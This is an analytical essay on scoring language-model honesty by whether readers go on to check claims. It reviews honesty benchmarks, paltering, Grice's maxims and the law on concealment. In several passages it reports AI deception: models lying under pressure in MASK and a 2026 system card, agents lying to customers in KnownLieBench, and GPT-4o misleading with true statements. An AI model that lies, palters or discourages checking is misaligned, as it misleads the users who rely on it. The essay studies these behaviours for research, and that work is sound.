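# Measuring AI honesty by its effect on whether listeners go on to verify

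## What honesty tests usually score, and what they leave out

Honesty evaluations test whether people can trust what a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes. Testers mostly score the answer alone, checking whether it is true and whether it matches what the same model answers when nobody gives it a reason to distort the truth. A newer idea, so far only a proposal, is to also score whether the model's statements lead people to verify the claims that need verifying.

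Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a herbal supplement helps with anxiety. The only evidence is a forty-person trial with no placebo group, in which participants reported feeling less anxious after a month. The chatbot might answer, "In clinical research, people who took it reported less anxiety," or it might answer, "In one small trial without a placebo group, people who took it reported less anxiety. Look at the trial before you rely on it." Both answers are true, but a reader given the first orders a bottle and puts off seeing a doctor, while a reader given the second opens the trial, sees how weak the evidence is, and makes the appointment. This example is invented, and only experiments can show whether real readers respond to wording this neatly.

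A system is truthful if what it says is true, so the "one small trial" and "clinical research" answers are both truthful. It is honest if what it conveys matches what it believes, as far as it has beliefs. If the model rates the evidence as weak when asked neutrally, the "one small trial" answer is honest, but the "clinical research" answer is honest only if we judge it by its literal meaning and ignore its suggestion that the science is solid. Accounts of honesty differ on whether such suggestions count, and on whether an effect on the reader is part of honesty at all.

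A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about eight in ten of the claims it makes with 80 percent confidence should be true. Calibration is of little use in this case because measuring it takes many statements, and neither answer gives a number for its confidence. The "clinical research" answer does contain a confidence cue, which is anything in a statement that suggests how sure the speaker is.

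Checking, or verification, is any step a reader takes to test a claim before acting on it, such as opening a source, searching the web or asking for evidence. Reliance is acting on the system's answer. Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. A reader can check a claim and then rely on it, which would have been the right response if the trial had been a good one. A reader can also skip the check and still accept a right answer. If the supplement happens to work, the person who ordered the bottle has done this, and a measure of overreliance will not register the skipped check.

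### Truth, self-knowledge and lies

The "clinical research" answer would do well on the best-known tests. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions designed to draw out misconceptions that models pick up from human writing, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles leads to arthritis. Lin and colleagues marked the answers themselves, against a strict standard of literal truth about the real world. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always answered "No comment" would get a perfect score. They therefore added a second score for informativeness. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, gave true answers to 58 percent of the questions and answers both true and informative to 21 percent, compared with 94 and 87 percent for their human participant. Either answer about the supplement would pass on both counts. Lin and colleagues suspected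 that false answers about law or health were more likely to deceive people than false answers about proverbs, which is plausible, but they didn't test this on readers.

*BEHONEST* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024) counts several properties as honesty. Its ten scenarios test whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, whether it deceives and whether it stays consistent. Because a model's knowledge can't be observed directly, the paper treats a question as known if the model got it right when its answer was sampled repeatedly. The self-knowledge rate is the share of all questions that the model either knows and answers correctly or does not know and declines. One deception scenario has the model play a werewolf in the party game Werewolf and counts how often it hides its identity. The role calls for hiding, so a high rate is weak evidence about how the model treats a user. One consistency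 scenario uses template text in place of a real user's reply. It sends "Are you sure?" followed by a random wrong answer, and records whether the model sticks to its first choice.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, object that game-like scenarios do not directly measure lying, and that many supposed honesty tests really measure how much a model knows. They define a lie as a statement S that differs from the speaker's belief B and is made with the intent that a receiver take S as true. They find B by asking the model about a plain matter of fact three times in a neutral way, with two further indirect questions when the matter is yes-or-no. If the answers conflict, they record no belief. They find S by putting the same model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient, such as drafting a press statement. A second model identifies which version of the fact each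 answer asserts, and a program compares S with B. The honesty score is one minus the share of examples with a lie, and evasions do not count as lies.

Honesty and knowledge were clearly separate in Ren and colleagues' results. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). But the "clinical research" answer would still not count as a lie. Asked neutrally whether people in a trial reported less anxiety, the model would again answer yes, so its statement S would equal its belief B. If the question were whether the supplement works, a model with no settled view would be scored as "no belief", which is not a lie either. Ren and colleagues test only for explicit falsehoods and deliberately leave out cases where a model withholds true information. They also build the intent to mislead into the scenarios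 without checking for it separately. No receiver reads S, so the test cannot measure whether anyone would believe it or look it up.

### Honesty testing in 2026

At least one leading lab now uses MASK in describing its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has an honesty section covering factual hallucinations, MASK and two narrower tests. Mythos 5.1 did worse under pressure than recent Claude models, more often following an operator's instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. An outside summary of the company's April 2026 card, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, gives the earlier Claude Mythos Preview an honesty rate of 95.4 percent on MASK, whereas the best of the ten models that Ren and colleagues listed a year earlier lied on 26.6 percent of examples. Lying under pressure has become fairly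 rare in these models, at least on this test, so what the test leaves out is now more interesting.

The September card also reports that, on factual questions answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net accuracy was slightly lower, but the difference was within the error bars. Whether this trade is good for users depends a lot on what they do with the extra wrong answers. If they check them, they mostly lose time, but the net score is the same whether they check or not.

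Scores like these depend on the test as well as the model. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, tested one model in a text adventure whose game engine tracked whether the quest was finished. When the model could declare the quest only complete or unreachable, it made one of those strong claims in 38 of 40 games. When it could also answer "incomplete", it made them in 7 of 40 games with the same four set-ups. Adding one sentence to explain what counted as winning reduced false verdicts from 18 of 59 games to none of 58. These results come from one model in one invented world, and the effect sizes probably won't carry over. Still, adding a reader to an honesty test introduces more design choices of this kind.

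In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "pragmatic distortion" for the kind of answer that causes the trouble in the supplement case, a technically true statement that misleads through framing, selective emphasis or implication. They reviewed 50 benchmarks for deception and honesty. All 50 test for fabricated content and 18 percent test for omission. Three touch on pragmatic distortion, but none makes it the main subject. Shi and colleagues attribute this neglect to difficulty, since a tester has to judge what recipients would infer. One way to find out would be to show the statement to some recipients. They also write that overconfidence suppresses verification, which is the effect at issue here, but the two studies they cite for it are about how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and neither records what readers do.

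Benchmarks from autumn 2026 still mostly leave out whether listeners go on to verify what a model tells them. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a judge rates how models behave towards scripted personas. In *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception by AI agents, volunteers reviewed records of what the agents had done but took no part in the scenarios. Full Fact, the fact-checking charity behind *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, is building a public test of leading models' output.

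### Studies with a reader in them

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports a study in which 300 people read real model answers to requests that contained a false statement. Across the models and languages in the study, 65.3 percent of the answers to information-seeking requests of this kind pushed back against the falsehood, which a conventional test would record as a success. But the answers averaged about 47 lines, and the pushback took up two or three of them. English speakers rated the statement inaccurate 28.7 percent of the time after reading an answer that corrected it only indirectly, and 46.7 percent of the time after an explicit refutation. Results for German speakers were similar. Among Chinese speakers, beliefs shifted reliably only after answers that first affirmed the statement and then corrected it indirectly, which nobody had predicted. The material was hard exam content,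 so the low percentages may partly reflect people who could not follow the answer, but the label on an answer was still a poor guide to what readers took from it.

Participants in that study also listed three search terms they would use next. Asking for these terms is very nearly asking about checking, but the researchers used the lists to confirm that people had engaged with the answer, and they measured belief.

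Psychologists measure checking as a trait of the person. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such instruments, describes a 13-item questionnaire called the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale. Over six studies with 1,341 people, higher scores predicted more frequent and more varied verification, and better judgement of which claims were true. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) describes the task for judging claims. Participants have a chatbot generate twelve statements, then mark each one correct, incorrect or unsure. They may open the source link that comes with each statement. Researchers use the task to score the participant, but much the same set-up could score the chatbot if they kept the participants comparable and varied the wording of the statements.

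The closest existing benchmark is KnownLieBench, introduced in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026). It uses a simulated listener, a model that stands in for a human reader and decides whether to accept, reject or check a statement. The model under test plays a customer-service agent whose employer owes the customer something, such as a refund, but would rather not pay it. The researchers first confirm with a neutral question that the model knows about the debt. Another model plays the customer, who can look up the policy at any point and is more likely to do so the less it trusts the agent. The main comparison covered 11 models that lied fairly often. Given an incentive but no instruction to lie, they lied in about 38 percent of cases, whether the customer started out trusting or wary. The wary customer caught 72 percent of the lies, and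 the trusting one caught 32 percent.

So the same lie does far more damage to a listener who doesn't check, at least in simulation. But the researchers wrote the rule that ties trust to checking, and they warn against treating the results as estimates of how people behave. In its September card, Anthropic likewise called a result on influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. KnownLieBench also counts a lie only when the judge can quote a false claim, so it would not count a true, soothing remark that an agent used to discourage the customer from looking at the policy.

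Searches of research papers and news coverage up to December 2026 found no established benchmark that scores honesty by what readers later check. Evidence about the idea therefore has to come from studies done for other purposes.

### From a statement to a score

A benchmark that measured AI honesty by its effect on whether readers go on to verify would have to connect a statement, the reader's decision, a recorded check, a score and a use for the score.

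The tester needs to fix the statement's wording and know how well the evidence supports it, so that they can tell when a check was called for. The reader then decides whether to accept the statement, reject it or check it. That decision depends on the wording, but also on the stakes, the time available and past experience with chatbots, among other things. The tester cannot see the decision itself, only signs of it, such as a click on the link to the trial. A reader who phones a pharmacist instead is recorded as someone who didn't check.

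The simplest score is the checking rate, the share of statements that get checked or of readers who check. On its own, it would favour a chatbot that makes everything sound doubtful. The checking gap avoids this by subtracting the checking rate on right statements from the rate on wrong ones. But both answers in the supplement case are literally true, so a tester who sorts statements by literal truth would count the "clinical research" answer as right and score the skipped check in its favour. To catch the problem, the tester has to sort answers by whether the claim the reader takes away is true, and someone has to decide what that claim is.

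A lab could publish the score next to its MASK results to describe a finished model, or it could train a model to raise the score. Training would favour whatever wording changes readers' clicks in the way the score rewards, which might not leave readers better informed.

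## Whether an effect on the reader can count as honesty

A score based on what readers do next could be useful and still have little to do with honesty, which most people think of as a matter of what the speaker says and believes. Whether to call such a score a measure of honesty is partly a question about words, but the answer also determines what testers have to measure and whom they blame for a bad score.

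### The case for judging the words alone

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, wanted a standard that a regulator or certifying body could enforce. They rejected a rule against damaging falsehoods because, to show damage, an investigator has to trace causes well beyond the statement itself, which is difficult and expensive. The investigator would also miss people who were harmed only indirectly or who never realised they had been deceived. For example, the person who ordered the herbal supplement and put off seeing a doctor might never connect the harm to one sentence from a chatbot.

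These arguments are weaker against a measure of checking. The reader either opens the trial next or doesn't, so an experimenter has much less to trace. The experimenter can also count skipped checks even if readers don't notice they skipped them.

The standard that Evans and colleagues prefer forbids "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. One way to judge feasibility is to compare systems. Suppose a sales bot claims that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one band of it. The claim is negligent if almost all other systems selling hats would have given a more truthful answer. The standard does not depend on why the system made the statement or how any particular listener reacts, and it almost always lets the system stay silent. Evans and colleagues call this narrow truthfulness.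 They would also like systems to be broadly truthful, which includes not misleading people with true statements, but think that goal is too vague to enforce.

They also prefer truthfulness to honesty, where honesty means asserting only what the system believes. It is hard to tell what an AI system believes. A rule about beliefs also has a loophole, because an honest system that would be rewarded for making a false statement has an incentive to start believing it.

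The standard is meant to ignore listeners' reactions, but it still takes listeners into account in two places. The first is ambiguous statements, such as "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", which is true of height but false of volume. Evans and colleagues would have evaluators weight each meaning by how likely a listener is to take it. The second is a footnote that contrasts an unconfident claim with a confident estimate, such as a declaration that God is exactly 72 percent likely to exist. The estimate implies that listeners have little reason to consult other sources, whereas the unconfident claim encourages them to look elsewhere. This is part of why Evans and colleagues would treat unconfident claims leniently, so the standard relies here on an assumption about whether listeners check.

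### The reply that words are a proxy

One critic of the proposal replied that explicit claims matter only as a proxy for what a statement does to the person who receives it. For example, someone might rely on a warning system that outputs "Everything is fine" when there has been no nuclear launch and "Kittens are cute" when there has. If there has been no launch and the system has this information but outputs "Kittens are cute", the sentence is true, yet the reader will believe there has been a launch and run for shelter. An evaluator who checked the sentence against the facts about kittens would pass it. The evaluator could instead use the code to translate the sentence, but only because the code has just two entries. Ordinary conversation has no such list, so the evaluator has to look at what the reader now believes or ask the system whether it has misled anyone.

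The critic had two further worries about systems that gain by misleading people. A ban on falsehoods may just push such a system towards other ways of misleading them. And if people learn that it never states falsehoods, they may trust it more in general and become less alert to those other methods. The second worry matters a lot here, because a deserved reputation for literal truth gives people a good reason to stop checking. The critic expected both effects and guessed that most standards of this kind would do more harm than good, but conceded that the argument showed only that such an outcome was plausible.

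Some evidence suggests that true statements are enough to mislead people. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told GPT-4o to promote conspiracy theories using only true claims, and it was largely effective. A fact-checker reviewing its messages claim by claim would have found little to flag. But GPT-4o had instructions to mislead, and GPT 5.2, a later model, largely resisted instructions to promote conspiracies. The finding also concerns what people believed, so it doesn't show whether they looked anything up.

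Evans and colleagues have a partial answer, which they call truthfulness amplification. A user who suspects that a true statement is misleading can ask a follow-up question, such as whether a day of independent research would change the user's mind. This amounts to asking the system whether a check is worth making, and a truthful system would have to say yes about the supplement. But someone who doesn't think of reading the trial probably won't think of asking this either. The critic added that a system that can model a particular user more accurately can also better predict when that user will not ask.

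The critic admitted that judging by impact has its own difficulty. People who are told that Steve is the kind of man who would wear slippers to a baseball game will guess some things about him more accurately and other things less accurately. Almost any remark misleads somebody about something, so an evaluator has to decide which beliefs matter. An evaluator who measures whether readers check a claim only has to decide whether it was worth checking before they acted on it.

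### Implied meaning and degrees of honesty

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how people take more from a sentence than it literally states. He argued in 1975 that people in a conversation assume the other person is cooperating. When the aim is to exchange information, a cooperative speaker gives as much as the aim requires, says only what they believe and have evidence for, stays relevant and is clear. Listeners use these rules, which Grice called maxims, to fill in what a speaker leaves out.

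Someone who reads "In clinical research, people who took it reported less anxiety" assumes that the chatbot has mentioned whatever matters to the purchase. A cooperative speaker who knew that the research was one forty-person trial without a placebo group would have said so. Because the chatbot did not, the reader reasonably but wrongly concludes that the research was better than that.

Psychologists use "paltering" to mean actively using true statements to create a false impression. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) give the example of a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate. The recruiter truthfully tells her that more than a hundred people applied and that the ten strongest had interviews, and she concludes that she has serious rivals. Lying by omission depends more on the target failing to ask. Rogers and colleagues cite an earlier experiment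 on the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive, in which buyers who asked no direct question never heard about the fault. A palter sounds like an answer, so it plausibly makes the buyer less likely to ask.

Rogers and colleagues found that people who paltered defended themselves by pointing out that their words were true, while their targets focused on the false impression. Once targets discovered the deception, they judged it about as harshly as an outright lie. One co-author, Francesca Gino, later faced accusations of fabricating data in other papers, which Gino denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the data for this paper, the three co-authors who knew said Gino had helped collect data only for one pilot study.

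Researchers now look for the same behaviour in language models. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) lists paltering as one way a model can disregard the truth, and *JANUS* (2026) tests models for distortion in messages that stay factually grounded.

Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, argue that honest speech means following all of Grice's maxims, not only the one against saying what you disbelieve. They retell the story of Saint Athanasius, whose persecutors rowed up to him on a river and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He answered "Not far away" and rowed on. He believed what he said but misled them. On this account honesty comes in degrees, so Athanasius was more honest than a liar but less honest than if he had given his name. A speaker can hold back a little or a lot, and can also obscure the important fact with too much detail. The "clinical research" answer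 would then be less honest than the "one small trial" answer but more honest than a claim that trials have proved the supplement works.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add their own maxim, Consideration. A speaker should not assert something if they have reason to think that the listener, given the stakes, would not rely on it after seeing the speaker's evidence. In their example, Norma has read the weather report and reasonably believes that it won't rain. If Bob is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a short walk, she can tell him it won't rain. If he is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain, she should hedge, even though she is just as sure.

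This comes close to a rule about checking, because it depends on whether the listener would want better evidence before acting. The same sentence about the supplement could therefore be honest enough for someone who is only curious, but not for someone deciding whether to take it or see a doctor.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues would not call every AI system "honest" or dishonest. They tie honesty to trust, which they distinguish from reliance, and they think trust makes sense only towards something we can appropriately treat as a person. If a system is purely a tool, they would talk about its reliability instead. Someone who accepts this could keep the checking score but rename it.

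### Stopping an inquiry, in law

American law already treats some ways of stopping someone from checking a fact as equivalent to lying. Section 550 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the common law on civil wrongs, covers a party to a transaction who "intentionally prevents the other from acquiring material information", by concealment or other action. That party is liable for the other's financial loss as though they had stated that the hidden matter did not exist. The Supreme Court of Arkansas quoted the section in full in *Baskin v. Collins* (1991).

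An old treatise on contracts, available online as Chest of Books' *Sec 284 Active Concealment*, lists cases in which a remark was enough to count as concealment. One seller warned a buyer that a mule kicked, so the buyer skipped the examination that would have revealed it was lame and malformed. Another seller asked a buyer not to question the foreman, who could have exposed a misstatement about the number of cattle. The mule case resembles one in which a chatbot's soothing remark puts a reader off opening a source. The warning worked by keeping the buyer from looking, and it would have worked just as well if the mule really did kick.

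*Baskin v. Collins* shows the scope of the rule. Five men had bought a disused service station and were selling it to a couple who wanted to reopen it. One of the sellers told the couple that the underground fuel tanks dated from 1979 and should be no problem. The tanks did date from 1979, and they did not leak. But the seller had learned from a television newscast that new federal rules affecting service stations were coming, and he did not mention them. The buyers sued and lost. The court found no proof that the sellers had intentionally prevented them from learning about the regulation. It also found that the sellers had no duty to volunteer it, because both sides had equal access to it.

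The seller's reassurance may well have made the couple less inclined to look into the rules, but section 550 requires more than that. It supports the idea that preventing a check can be as bad as lying, but not that every skipped check should count against the speaker.

### Effect, foreseeable effect and intended effect

Suppose a tester randomly assigns people to read either the "clinical research" answer or the "one small trial" answer, and fewer people open the trial after reading the first. The random assignment lets the tester attribute the difference to the wording. The effect was foreseeable if someone who thought about the wording beforehand could have predicted it, and the tester needs a forecast to show this. It was intended if the chatbot chose the wording to keep people away from the trial, and showing this requires evidence about why the system chose those words.

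Most philosophers reserve "deception" for intended effects. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes this as a standard view, on which someone who misleads by accident causes a false belief without deceiving anyone. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) similarly defines deception in language models as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. The rater guide in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) also excludes ordinary mistakes from deception, along with confident language that shows no sign of an attempt to mislead. The "clinical research" answer would probably not count as deceptive under that guide.

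Other researchers leave intention out, largely because nobody can observe it. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a way to audit AI systems from conversation transcripts, counts a selectively incomplete answer as deception if it creates a material false impression, so the "clinical research" answer would count. The test in *AI Deception* (2025) is whether a system's output leads people to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system. The supplement case would meet that test only if the system gained something, for instance if its task were to sell the bottle. The glossary of *From Hallucination to Scheming* uses a separate term, "behavioral deception", for misleading output that results from how a model was trained and serves no goal of the model's.

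Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give the most direct measure of effect in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. They had language models hold conversations in four settings, such as a seller persuading a buyer to view a house, and estimated how much further from the truth the listener's beliefs were at the end than at the start. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with this measure, compared with 0.67 for having a model label each remark as deceptive or not and 0.61 for counting false statements.

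People's sense of what is deceptive seems to depend on more than the number of falsehoods. The evidence for this measure is weaker. Another measure, which records how far beliefs move in any direction, reached 0.74, and 60 conversations are too few to conclude much from the difference. The listener was also a language model that had not been prompted to be suspicious. Honest mistakes should have been rare, because the speakers had the true facts in their instructions. But a chatbot answering real questions makes many honest mistakes, which a measure of this kind would count as deception.

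A conversation's effect on what a reader believes can also differ from its effect on whether the reader checks. One reader may form a false belief but open the source anyway and drop it. Another may reach a true belief by luck and never learn how weak the evidence was. Abdulhai and colleagues would record damage in the first conversation if it ended before the reader opened the source, and none in the second.

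Foreseeable effect looks like a more workable test of honesty than intention or bare effect. Testers usually can't observe intention, and the bare effect includes accidents that no speaker could have predicted. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues already allow for something like foreseeable effect. If Norma worries about Bob relying on her forecast and hides the worry, she may be foreseeably misleading him. If she never considers what is at stake for him, she is negligently misleading him. In both cases she falls short of full honesty.

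A tester could adapt the comparison that Evans and colleagues propose for falsehoods by asking other systems to predict whether people who read a given answer would open the trial. If most of these systems correctly predict that people would not, the system that wrote the answer could have predicted it too. This works only if models can predict what readers check, which would need testing.

### Careless and suspicious readers

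The main objection is that the checking rate depends on the reader, whom the speaker doesn't choose. Some people rarely click on a source, and others look up most things. The same carefully worded answer might have a checking rate of 5 percent in the first group and 70 percent in the second (these figures are invented). If the score varies that much for the same answer, it mostly measures the readers' habits.

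This objection to the bare checking rate seems right. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues avoid the problem by separating honesty from the listener's actual reaction. Someone may tell a carefully researched truth that the listener finds so unlikely that they take it for a lie. The speaker was still honest, because a fully informed and well-meaning bystander would have advised the listener to trust the speaker. The law of deceit similarly requires a victim to show that they relied justifiably on the false statement.

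A tester could imitate the bystander by averaging over many ordinary readers and assigning the wordings at random, so that one odd reader has little effect on the result. But this doesn't help if readers in general are too trusting, because even a very honest system would then get a low checking rate.

A better reply is to tie the score to the speaker's doubt. An honest system conveys what it believes, so its statements should prompt more checking when it is less sure. The tester would collect statements the system is sure of and statements it is unsure of, show both kinds to similar readers, and see whether they check the unsure ones more often. Using invented figures again, careless readers might check 5 percent of the sure statements and 15 percent of the unsure ones, while suspicious readers check 70 and 80 percent. The two groups check at very different rates, but the rise is ten points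 in both. Real groups would rarely match so well, and people who check nothing or everything show no rise, however the system words its answers.

The doubt-based score differs from the checking gap, which compares wrong statements with right ones. A system that is sincerely and confidently wrong does badly on the checking gap, because its readers see no reason to check. It can do well on the doubt-based score, because it conveyed exactly how sure it was. That result is right as a measure of honesty, but it doesn't protect the reader from the error, so a tester would want both scores. Stakes also complicate the comparison. If Consideration is part of honesty, a small doubt about a drug dose should prompt more checking than a large doubt about a film's release date.

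A system could not earn a good doubt-based score by hedging everything, because its readers couldn't tell the doubtful claims from the solid ones. Evans and colleagues foresaw a version of this problem, in which every statement comes with caveats and people ignore them as they ignore terms of service. Displays of doubt can also mislead. The critic of their proposal pointed out that when a system known for its expertise claims to have no idea about something, people may take that as evidence that the matter is unclear, even if the system has a firm view.

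It is hard to find out how sure the system is. A tester can put the same question to it many times and see how often the answer changes, or ask in a neutral setting, as Ren and colleagues do in MASK. Both methods infer belief from behaviour. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method whose feedback depends only on a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct.

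An AI weather reporter illustrates the problem. Its developers can check its answers about temperature and rainfall against measurements, but they have no measurements of sunshine. During training, a system that reports its best guess earns the same reward as one that gives whatever answer the evaluators would mark as true. The developers can't tell which of the two they have, and the two may give different answers about sunshine.

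The theorem is about certainty, so it does not show that dishonest systems are likely, and it concerns training rather than testing. But a tester who infers doubt from answers has much the same problem, because a system that shows doubt wherever it expects testers to look for it could pass for one that reports its doubt faithfully. Testers would therefore have more reason to trust a doubt-based score on questions they can answer themselves than on questions where they depend on the system.

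## From the decision to check to a score

Someone who looked up every sentence a chatbot wrote would save little time by using it. A tester therefore has to say when a check is worth making before scoring a wording by the checking it leads to.

### When a check pays

Suppose a reader thinks there is a probability q that a claim is wrong, and would lose an amount L by acting on it if it is. Acting without checking has an expected loss of q × L. A check costs c in time and effort, and catches an error with probability d. If it does, the reader avoids the loss, so the expected loss with a check is c + q × (1 − d) × L. The check pays when

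q × d × L > c

In the herbal supplement example, with invented figures, a reader loses $200 if the supplement is useless, counting the bottle and a month's delay in seeing a doctor. Finding and reading the trial costs $10 of the reader's time, and there is a 50 percent chance that its weaknesses would put the reader off. Someone who reads the "clinical research" answer might see a 5 percent chance that the supplement is useless. A check is then worth 0.05 × 0.5 × $200, or $5, which is less than it costs. Someone who reads the "one small trial" answer might put the chance at 25 percent, which makes the same check worth $25. Both readers decide sensibly given what they believe, but their decisions differ because the wording changes q.

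A link to the trial mostly changes c and d. If the link cuts the cost of checking to $2, and a note about what to look for raises the chance of spotting the problem to 80 percent, a check is worth $8 even to the reader who sees only a 5 percent risk. So a chatbot can encourage checking without expressing more doubt. A link to the seller's own page would also be quick to open, but it would lower d, because the seller is unlikely to point out what is wrong with the trial.

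A check is useful only if its result could change what the reader does, so d has to be the chance that the reader finds the error and acts on it. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, apply the same logic to language models that must decide when to verify a partner's work. Their benchmark has 324 scenarios with stated odds and prices, so they can calculate the cheapest choice at every step. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 to test a junior source, although the test reduced their expected later losses by only 0.046.

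Unnecessary testing was common. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was to skip an optional test, Claude Sonnet 5 bought one 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. Of the 108 unnecessary tests that the models bought, 61 would have been useless even if they had been free. Some models also skipped tests worth buying. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of 42 cases. Chu and Huang conclude that how often a model verifies is a poor proxy for well-calibrated trust. Their results also matter for simulated listeners, because Claude Sonnet 5 might check far more often than the stakes justify in that role, while GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every stage in 314 of the 324 scenarios.

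People seem to respond to parts of this arithmetic, even though they don't do it in their heads. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and describes evidence that people weigh the benefit of thinking harder against the effort it takes. For example, people are less likely to accept bad advice when they want to avoid sending an unprofessional email to their boss than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. The email has a larger L in the model.

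The rule treats each claim in isolation, but readers also learn about the chatbot by checking, which is useful if they plan to ask it more questions. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, relying on a single adviser has a slightly higher initial cost than reserving two advisers' routes (1.860 against 1.837), but it reveals whether that adviser is any good, and the total expected cost falls from 9.282 to 8.681. A new user may therefore have good reason to check claims that an experienced user can accept unchecked.

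### Vigilance and trust

The model takes q as given, but a reader who isn't paying attention may never estimate it. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. They say that whether vigilance about other people's competence is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes and how reliable it is, which correspond roughly to c and d. They also expect people to put almost no effort into a claim that doesn't matter to them, which is the case where L is close to zero.

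They use this last point to reinterpret a well-known experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues. Participants read statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal saying whether it was true or false. As Gilbert's team predicted, people who were distracted during a "false" signal later remembered the statement as true. That seemed to show that people accept whatever they hear and only afterwards reject some of it. But learning that a Monishna is not a star had no consequences for the participants. When other researchers used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", they did not find this automatic acceptance. A test of checking that uses trivia would probably have the same weakness, because participants would have little reason to look anything up.

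Sperber and colleagues also ask how people who trust by default could tell when to be suspicious unless they were already a little vigilant. They compare communication to walking through a crowd. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also casually watch everyone's path and become more alert when someone behaves oddly. On this view, vigilance is the opposite of blind trust but is compatible with trust in general.

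Wording could therefore affect checking in two ways. It could give an attentive reader a reason to doubt the claim, or it could stop the reader from becoming attentive. In the model, both are changes in q. This is probably good enough for a score, since a tester sees the same missing check either way. But the remedies may differ, because a reader who isn't paying attention may not notice a carefully chosen percentage.

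Trust can also build up over many conversations. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) models this trust as a way to check less often. Two players meet repeatedly, and in each round each can cooperate or cheat. For a sales bot, cooperating might mean recommending a product that suits the customer, and cheating might mean pushing a more expensive one. A cautious player checks what the other did in every round, and each check reduces its payoff. A trusting player does the same only until the other has cooperated three more times than it has cheated. After that, the trusting player keeps cooperating and checks about one round in four, but returns to checking every round if it finds cheating. In the simulation, a population of 100 players copies the strategies that do well.

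When checking didn't lower a player's payoff, the cautious and trusting strategies both did well. As the deduction for each check grew, the cautious strategy quickly became rare, and the trusting one was the most common until the deduction was large enough for players who always cheated to take over. But trusting players who checked too rarely lost out to players who cooperated just long enough to earn trust and then cheated. Whenever there was a deduction for checking, the trusting strategy did best with an intermediate amount of checking.

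These are simulations of a simple game, and a chatbot's mistakes are usually not planned betrayals, but an error does the same damage to someone who has stopped checking, whatever its cause. If real users behave like the trusting players, an experiment that shows each person one answer from an unfamiliar chatbot will overstate how much the chatbot's regular users check. A tester could allow for this by giving participants a run of accurate answers before the one being tested.

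There is some evidence that people who trust an AI system look less at the material behind its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on the system agreed with it more often (a correlation of 0.425) and used its explanations slightly more (0.26). Those who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report lower reliance. The study can't show whether distrust leads people to the evidence or reading the evidence makes them more doubtful.

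Sperber's later work suggests that checking has a benefit readers don't count when they decide whether to check. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, defends the view that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of hearers' vigilance. If something similar is true of companies that sell chatbots, each person who checks an answer and complains about it helps other users but puts in all the effort. People would then check too little even if they all followed the rule exactly.

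### Four possible scores

Let v be the share of readers who check a claim. Readers differ in what they have at stake and how busy they are, so v is the share who think a check is worth the trouble. Wording that raises q should raise v.

A tester could start with the change in checking rate, which is v for the wording under test minus v for a baseline wording of the same answer. A flat assertion isn't a neutral baseline, because by Grice's maxims it already suggests that the speaker has good evidence. Using no answer as the baseline would mix the effect of having an answer with the effect of its wording. The baseline closest to the idea of honesty is a version that states the strength of the evidence and the system's confidence. A negative score then means that people check less than they would if they were told both. Different writers would produce different versions of this baseline, but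 for any given set of answers, a poor choice shifts every wording's score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

The tester has to hold the answer fixed because people check some claims more than others, regardless of how a chatbot words them. Suppose readers check 80 percent of a system's wrong claims and 10 percent of its right ones. The overall checking rate is 13.5 percent if the system is wrong 5 percent of the time, but 31 percent if it is wrong 30 percent of the time. Comparing the two rates would make the less accurate system look much better at prompting checks, although readers respond to both the same way.

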